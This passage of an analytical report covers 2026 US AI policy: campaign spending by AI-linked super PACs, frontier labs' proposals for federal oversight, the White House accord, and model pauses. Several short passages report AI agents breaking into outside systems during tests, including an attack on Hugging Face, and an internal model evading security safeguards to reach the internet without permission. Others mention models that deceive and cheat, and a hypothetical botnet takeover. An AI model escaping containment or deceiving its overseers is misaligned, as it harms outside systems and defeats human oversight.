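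Google and Meta have moved less. Both belong to the CCIA, and Schruers said in the December debate that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonised national approach. That position would allow a strict federal law, but not one that lets each state add to it. Individual members may disagree, but federal lobbying reports reveal little about their positions, because they disclose how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took.

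### Who paid for the election campaigns

Most of the election money went through two kinds of organisation. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also spend on politics but generally doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's FEC filing lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

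Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in planned funding. Its network pushes for a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. The main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Public First formed in response. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

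The table separates the money of companies from that of the people who run them or invest in them.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | Investors; their firm paid at least half |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 | Company |
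| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million disclosed | Company |
| Dario Amodei and five other Anthropic employees | Public First's main super PAC | $3.15 million | Personal |
| Meta | Two committees named American Tech Excellence and META California | $65 million | Company |

The filings support most of these figures. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records a $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management, part of Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm, and attributes half to each founder. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles FEC data, reports that the two men each gave another $12.5 million in August 2025 and dates the Brockmans' gifts to September 2025.

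Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) doesn't list OpenAI itself among Leading the Future's donors up to March 2026, but OpenAI employees evidently thought Brockman's gifts reflected on the company. After they objected, he withdrew a further $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's main super PAC. Transformer reports that employees of rival labs also gave to it, including one at Google DeepMind who contributed $250,000. So a lab's staff don't necessarily share its leaders' politics.

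Anthropic's total contribution is less certain. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic, which would be $40 million. The company has disclosed only $20 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes that federal election law doesn't require the nonprofit to report its donors. Public First Action also funds super PACs, whose filings don't identify the original donors of that money. It supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that one of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised by the end of September.

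Leading the Future's disclosures have a similar gap. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main super PAC's filings show only about $50 million for that period. Much of the rest may have gone to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors either.

The Meta figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, and are less trustworthy than the FEC records. Besides the two committees in the table, the tracker lists Forge the Future, which works on Texas state races, and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. Spending on state elections would make sense for a company worried about state laws. In June 2026, the tracker described the two large committees as dormant and counted only $1.9 million of spending across all of Meta's groups, so most of the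 money was still unused.

### What the money bought

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from FEC data | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending, as NDTV Profit reports it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

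Which side spent more depends on the measure. The first row counts only money that super PACs reported spending to support or oppose federal candidates. The second includes the total Public First gives for itself, which is more than twice what its two candidate-focused super PACs reported. Spending on state races and nonprofits' issue advertising may explain part of the difference on both sides. For example, Public First ran advertisements in the Florida governor's race and gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress.

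Both networks spent more on Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, than on any other candidate. He was running in a Democratic primary for the House in June 2026. Essentially all the money that Leading the Future's network spent opposing candidates went to Think Big's campaign against him. He lost, and his defeat may have been the network's highest-profile achievement, according to NDTV Profit.

The result is weak evidence of what money can do in an election, because Jobs and Democracy PAC spent almost twice as much supporting Bores, according to Transformer. His defeat also changed little about AI policy, since the winner, Micah Lasher, promised to pursue the same AI regulation, Fortune (2026) reported. Other politicians may still have learned that sponsoring an AI bill can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. That deterrent effect would be valuable to the industry but is very hard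 to measure.

Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many held safe seats and had little record on AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports, citing WIRED, that the group lost most of the competitive races it entered. FEC data put the network's spending on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, at $5.2 million, somewhat more than press reports had estimated. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

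Public First entered fewer races and won a smaller share of them, but some of its winners had already written AI laws. Wiener is going to Congress, as is Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's law. Public First's Republican candidates did less well. According to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), the PAC spent about $860,000 supporting Scott Singer in one Florida district and $740,000 opposing his rival Daniel Franzese. Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primaries.

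Leading the Future did not always gain an ally when a candidate it supported won. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million from Leading the Future's network, also wants federal guardrails on AI.

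National politics probably mattered more than either network. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, several times as much as the two networks combined. He owns xAI, but he was backing Republicans generally, so his spending should not all be counted as spending on AI policy.

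The new Congress starts in January 2027 with 56 Democrats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what it passes. Leading the Future can therefore hope to block strict federal rules with the support of only a minority in Congress. But blocking legislation leaves SB 53 and the other state laws in force. To override those laws, Leading the Future's donors need a bill that 60 senators and Trump will support, and the Democrats whose votes they need are now asking for minimum federal standards.

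## June to September 2026: the companies ask for binding rules

While Congress argued over state laws, leaders of three frontier labs set out what they wanted from the federal government. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026. Anthropic followed on 10 June with a legislative framework and an essay by Amodei. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July under his own name, so it does not necessarily commit Google.

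By July the government had held back two companies' models without a law written for the purpose. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight in June. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". A lab that expects the government to step in anyway has a practical reason to want written rules, because it can't plan for an overnight order the way it can for a 30-day test.

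In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the timing differently. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, hoping legislators would later learn from developers' reports what to regulate. Amodei thinks that time has come, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding security flaws. This fits Anthropic's statement to Newsom in August 2024 that AI might be ready for prescriptive rules in as little as two or three years. He also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, which fits the record less well because his co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the bill in mid-2025.

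### The three proposals

The table compares OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's framework (2026) and Hassabis's plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large" developers and the most capable models, with no figures | Developers that train models with over 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Models that pass benchmark scores set by a new standards body |
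| Who tests | The developer, CAISI and certified private assessors | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | A government agency, directly or through a court | The standards body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Who chooses and pays the evaluators | The developer hires a yearly auditor; CAISI certifies other assessors and may give them grants | The developer engages an evaluator; the government could license, rate or assign evaluators and pool their funding | Mostly the industry pays for the standards body |
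| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount | Fines that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, with no rate | None named |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's condition on state laws would rule out the three-year freeze in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the power it proposes to give the government over dangerous models goes beyond anything then before Congress.

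### Which models the rules would cover

Anthropic's computing threshold matches the European Union's. Its spending test would also cover some companies that earn too little to have the main duties in SB 53. For example, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI research would not have those duties under SB 53, but would have all of them under Anthropic's framework.

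Hassabis would apply the rules to models based on what they can do, rather than their cost or computing power. This answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small but dangerous models. The standards body would keep the benchmarks current, perhaps revising its tests every quarter. But somebody has to test a model properly before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and a developer that expected to fail the safety tests might train its model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis hopes the label "Frontier Lab" will carry enough prestige that companies want it. That is plausible for a company that sells to large businesses and will probably advertise its scores anyway, but less plausible for one with something to hide.

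His rules would apply to a frontier model from any country, whether or not the developer publishes its weights. They would exempt anything below the frontier, including most work by start-ups and universities.

### Who could stop a release

OpenAI wants Congress to first give CAISI permanent legal status, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the law would require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to go ahead, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

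Because a model can be released automatically once the deadline passes, some models could reach the public unevaluated when CAISI is busy. Suppose the law allows 30 days, each evaluation occupies one team for all 30, and CAISI has three teams. If five labs submit models in the same week, two of those models will be released without an evaluation. A lab that feared a bad result could wait for a busy week to submit. Khan (2026) reviews each provision of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that the rule is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release.

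Khan also argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission doesn't really control whether a model is released. In her view, publishing the findings and holding companies liable for severe harm would work for most purposes, but not for a catastrophe, which a later lawsuit can't undo. Publication would still put some pressure on labs, because one that released a model after a government agency had found that it helped people make pathogens would invite lawsuits and lose customers. But this is a much weaker check than the revocable licence that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

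OpenAI defends its approach partly by saying that evaluation needs several sources of expertise, "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan agrees that there is value in not placing one government censor between a company and its customers.

Amodei's answer to that worry is to keep the power to block but restrict its use. In his essay he compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify, and says the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests that they could begin with a lighter system. In the fullest version, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

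- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified or independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court first. Another would stop it from acting on its own judgement of the risk. Under this second safeguard, if Alder's evaluator cleared a new model and the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency could challenge the evaluator's competence, independence or access, but not its conclusion.

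The comparison with aircraft is also looser than Amodei suggests. Regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers. Anthropic would make developers engage an evaluator "regularly" and publish a risk report at least every six months, but doesn't say the evaluator must finish before each release. An evaluator might therefore find a serious danger only after the public has used the model for months.

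Hassabis's proposal would begin as the weakest arrangement and later become one of the strictest. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before it could enter the US market. He doesn't say who would decide whether the tests met that standard, or by when. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

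Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all proposed bodies that could limit access to dangerous systems. Altman's own proposal, in the *Financial Times*, fits that description. It calls for a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. But OpenAI's blueprint for Congress specifically denies CAISI the power to block models. The three men agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but disagreed about what should happen when a model does badly.

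### Who picks the evaluators

Because so much would depend on the evaluators, it matters who hires them. OpenAI would let each large developer hire its own auditor every year. This creates a conflict of interest, and Khan notes that the usual remedies are to rotate auditors or have someone else select them.

Khan also questions whether the system needs private assessors. Governments tend to certify private firms when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors could probably start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. They would also work closer to the classified information that makes tests for weapons useful. She accepts that private firms may be needed later, as companies release more versions and use more models internally.

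Anthropic deals with the conflict more directly. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random in the most important cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so no evaluator would lose income by criticising a company. Evaluators could publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. These would be good protections, but most are suggestions. The firm requirement is that the developer use an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflict of interest, and Anthropic leaves open whether a fee from the developer counts as a financial interest.

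Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would do the testing itself, so a lab couldn't choose its own tester. But the labs would provide most of the body's money and help it write the first tests. Hassabis wants it eventually to create its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. He also told Axios that independent members should make up most of its board. He modeled this structure on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, using money they provide, under the supervision of a federal agency.

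### What OpenAI left for Congress to define

Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint never defines two terms that would decide whether its rules could be enforced. One is "severe risk", on which its evaluations, staff protections and liability rules all depend. The other is "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

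OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement as perhaps the most important safety problem of the coming decade, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would have to develop one with the frontier developers, using measurements that they supply. Khan thinks this would give the companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law, because whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the labs' knowledge, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself.

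She finds several other gaps:

- OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold for "large" developers lies or who pays for compliance, so it is unclear how much the rules would cost a start-up that was about to reach the frontier.
- Developers would decide what to remove from their public reports, and no official would hold a complete copy to check them against.
- OpenAI rejects a general exemption from liability but doesn't propose a standard of care, or say who could sue.
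- A developer that publishes its model weights can't see what people do with the copies, so the duty to report incidents would hardly affect it.

The order could matter even more, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. If one bill cancelled state laws and gave CAISI this work, SB 53 could end long before anything equivalent took effect. OpenAI says the override should come with its federal framework "in place", which could mean either enacted or operating.

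Khan concludes that the blueprint specifies the override far more fully than the measurements and thresholds. Her commentary doesn't really support this, since she also complains that the override's scope, state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", is vague enough to cause years of litigation. The override is just easier to enact. Some of the gaps are normal in a ten-page policy paper, and OpenAI expected legislators to fill them in. Anthropic provides more figures and definitions, but it also leaves others to decide when a risk of catastrophe becomes "significant".

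### OpenAI's change of position

During tests that summer, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so a check just before public release would have come too late. Some of the proposed reporting rules might not have covered the break-in either. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents involving "deployed models", which arguably excludes a model still being tested. Anthropic's definition covers stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt, but otherwise largely follows California's, so like California's it could exclude a harmless break-in.

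OpenAI's public position changed over the following weeks. On 15 July, its chief global affairs officer still argued for "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). In August, the company said its request for stricter duties in California was an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Fortune.

On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national regulation. "The prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments", he wrote (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessment of frontier models, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. It urged Congress to act before adjourning in December, but Congress had not done so by early that month.

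In June OpenAI had already written that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments", and had proposed compulsory evaluations and yearly audits. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the September statement as a reversal, which is too strong for its federal demands. They mainly added a deadline, and possibly a power to block releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requirements, which could mean that a model has to pass an evaluation before release, or only that somebody has to test it, as in the June blueprint.

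The change was clearer in California, where OpenAI endorsed four bills. NDTV reports that it had lobbied against some of them, and that the company acknowledged declining to endorse some of the measures in the past. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes what they would do:

- create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety;
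- set standards for AI auditors;
- protect children who use AI companion chatbots;
- make AI models follow federal screening standards meant to prevent biological attacks.

The bills on assessments and auditors would take up a subject that California had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. They also address the shortage of qualified auditors that Khan had identified in June, since a law requiring audits achieves little until there are enough people to do them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 largely because a state was making the rules.

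In September, OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, but also said that they should not restrict open models. This is hard to follow, because open models are harder to control than closed models of equal ability. Hassabis avoids this problem by applying the same tests to open and closed models.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three days after OpenAI's statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that testing models was no longer enough and that the companies had to slow down. It linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees had published in July.

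Amodei's first reason is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second is that the break-ins had shown what a large group of agents might do when pursuing the wrong goal. He worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he reached these figures.

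Amodei had thought that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. In his view, studying the alignment of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to make a serious accident much less likely. The same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown again, since researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's. It supports slowing down now only if researchers can already learn enough from today's models and the next ones are too dangerous to build at full speed, both of which Amodei believes.

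His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
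3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators would fill a gap in the summer's proposals, which focused on models that were already released or about to be. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have examined how the company isolated its agents before the test began. OpenAI's June blueprint came closest to filling the gap, because it proposed periodic outside assessments of internal monitoring and of powerful models used internally.

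Amodei acknowledges that the second step raises a legal problem. If Alder and Birch agreed to delay their next models, a competition authority might see the agreement as a conspiracy between rivals to hold back better products. In June OpenAI had asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Khan read this as a request for protection from antitrust law, and warned that companies could use the same protection to coordinate when they release models and how capable those models are. Pacing requires very similar coordination. Government supervision could make it acceptable, which is one reason Amodei says that some forms of coordination need official support.

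Amodei would prefer a law regulating all US frontier companies because it would also cover those that won't cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling such regulation "the most effective method of pacing". But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

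Altman replied that he agreed about pacing, which had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give evaluators employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI signed in November were narrower than that promise. Musk answered, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis, who had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

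Governments were less receptive than the companies. According to Alberto, Trump rejected the plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's development. Anthropic could still admit evaluators without anyone's permission. But the agreements between companies needed the Trump administration's help, and the agreements between countries also needed China's cooperation.

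### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

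The table compares the accord with what OpenAI and Amodei asked for earlier the same month. Neither gave details of penalties in September, so the penalties row uses the companies' June proposals.

| | OpenAI, 9 September | Amodei, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory national rules | A law for all US frontier companies, with voluntary standards until it passes | Voluntary |
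| Outside checks | Independent assessment of frontier models | Permanent evaluators inside each company | An outside auditor, but not a common one |
| Testing | Common standards, with evaluation before release | Evaluators assess models and how companies train them | No test method |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences" | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue | None |

The accord is weaker on every point. Signing it was consistent with asking for a law, and Amodei had said that companies should set voluntary standards while they waited for one. The accord also brought in xAI, which never signed the White House pledges of 2023. But Microsoft and Amazon, which did, are not among the six signatories, and legislators who dislike regulation can now argue that the industry has already agreed to police itself.

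Without a common auditor or test method, the results would also be hard to compare. Suppose Alder's auditor spends three months trying to get Alder's newest model to help with a pathogen, while Birch's auditor spends a week reading Birch's policies. Both companies could then announce that an outside auditor had examined their safety controls.

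## August to December 2026: delayed models and a second round of proposals

Several of the six signatories to the White House accord were already holding back models, though the accord did not require it. The table lists some of their pauses and delays since August.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Stated reason | Length | What continued | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
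| August | OpenAI: some work on its unreleased model Astra | It could not rule out a Critical cyber capability | Not stated | Work on other models | Not directly, though its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | No end date given | Work on less capable models, which the pause did not cover | Yes |
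| By mid-September | Meta: one model | Safety concerns | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Better protection of the model weights, and better alignment | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Small-scale research and development | No |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | It needs to get better at flagging misuse | Open-ended | Sales of existing models | None reported |
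| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Time for people to study the new model | 14 days for each model, as a trial | Safety and security research | No |

Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will delay pre-training again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. The hold on releases received less attention, although Eadicicco (2026) led with it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

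OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause, because a company that has just lost control of a model has few other options. However, Anthropic was under some pressure from its own staff. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

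If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase almost half of that lead. The actual loss may be smaller, because Anthropic is spending part of the time revising its pre-training data and the environments in which its models practise tasks, and some of that work would probably have been necessary anyway. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed two weeks earlier, rose more than 10 percent on the day of the announcement, The Business Times reports, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

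Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

A company that holds back a model's release still has the model. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered these models.

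### Amodei's five principles

Amodei announced Anthropic's delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he also outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest summary of its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it, when their staff start using it and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
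2. **Testing and audit.** A government agency, or a third party with government approval, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its release, its training or its internal use, following a clear procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier developer to admit them, as Amodei had already asked in September.
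4. **A waiting period.** After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The law would set safety and security standards for each level of capability. If a model reached a level and its developer did not meet the standards, the authorities could stop training or deployment.

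This is firmer than the list of options Anthropic published in June. It also applies earlier in a model's development, so it could cover a test of an unreleased model, like the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The second and fifth principles both let a government stop a model, but for different reasons. Suppose Alder is training a model so capable that the law requires protection against theft by a foreign state, and Alder's security falls short. Under the fifth principle, the authorities could stop training even if the model had behaved perfectly in every test. This rule resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped from its safety framework in February, except that a law would bind its rivals too.

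Amodei still opposes a general halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that every relevant country joined, which would remove the first objection but not the others.

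Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, though he thinks liability alone would not be enough. If Alder passed every required test but ignored a warning from its own engineers, its victims could still sue it for failing to take reasonable care.

To answer the worry about China, he backs three export-control bills that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI also supports the bills, and at the end of November legislators were negotiating whether to add them to the annual defence bill. The controls would also hold back both companies' competitors, so supporting them is weak evidence of how willing either company is to accept limits on itself.

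### How much a waiting period would slow a lab

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The comparison is fairly accurate. Suppose a new model would let Alder do research r times as fast as its old one. During a wait of W days, Alder can still use the old model to do work that would have taken W/r days with the new one. The wait therefore sets its research back by W × (1 − 1/r) days. The speed-ups below are invented.

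| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A wait delays progress only slightly when the new model is only slightly more useful than the old one, but by nearly the full length of the wait when the new model does most of the work. It also limits how many generations of models can be built in a year. Even if each model could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would allow about 26, so it would do little to stop a runaway process, though it would give researchers two weeks to examine each model. Amodei doesn't think current AI can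 build a successor without people, but expects that AI may be able to soon.

Enforcing the wait would be difficult. Somebody has to decide what counts as a large advance, and a lab could try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps. A law could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had completed a wait. Anthropic's trial exempts safety work, but the boundary is unclear, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it cheaper to train. Outsiders also can't see what a lab does with a model it hasn't released. Embedded evaluators would probably have to check this, and they could examine records of which models researchers had used and for what.

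### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle was that limits should be placed on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits should rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Their second was that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold.

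They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests. The company has published its own progress on the measure, although competitors can learn from that information.

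Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 1,024, so they predict it equally well. If Alder's model splits the sentence into ten tokens, its perplexity is 1,024^(1/10), or 2. If Birch's splits it into five, its perplexity is 1,024^(1/5), or 4. An outside tester could correct for this by scoring both models per character on the same text, provided neither had seen the text in training.

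A harder problem is that perplexity misses some gains in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became able to solve much harder problems by reasoning for longer. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and Altman and Brockman don't explain how a perplexity score would show how far a model exceeds a person.

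For the first threshold, they want the main test to be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Monitorability may be easier to measure than intelligence relative to people, since evaluators could plant forbidden actions in a model's work and count how many the company's monitors caught.

The table compares the two proposals of 30 November.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
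|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon a model may help build its successor, and training or use without adequate safeguards | How intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and progress past a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Measure | Days since training ended, and levels of capability still to be defined | Perplexity and other evaluations, with monitorability as the first test |
| Who decides | Congress and a qualified agency | Developers, through shared standards; society decides the ultimate limit |
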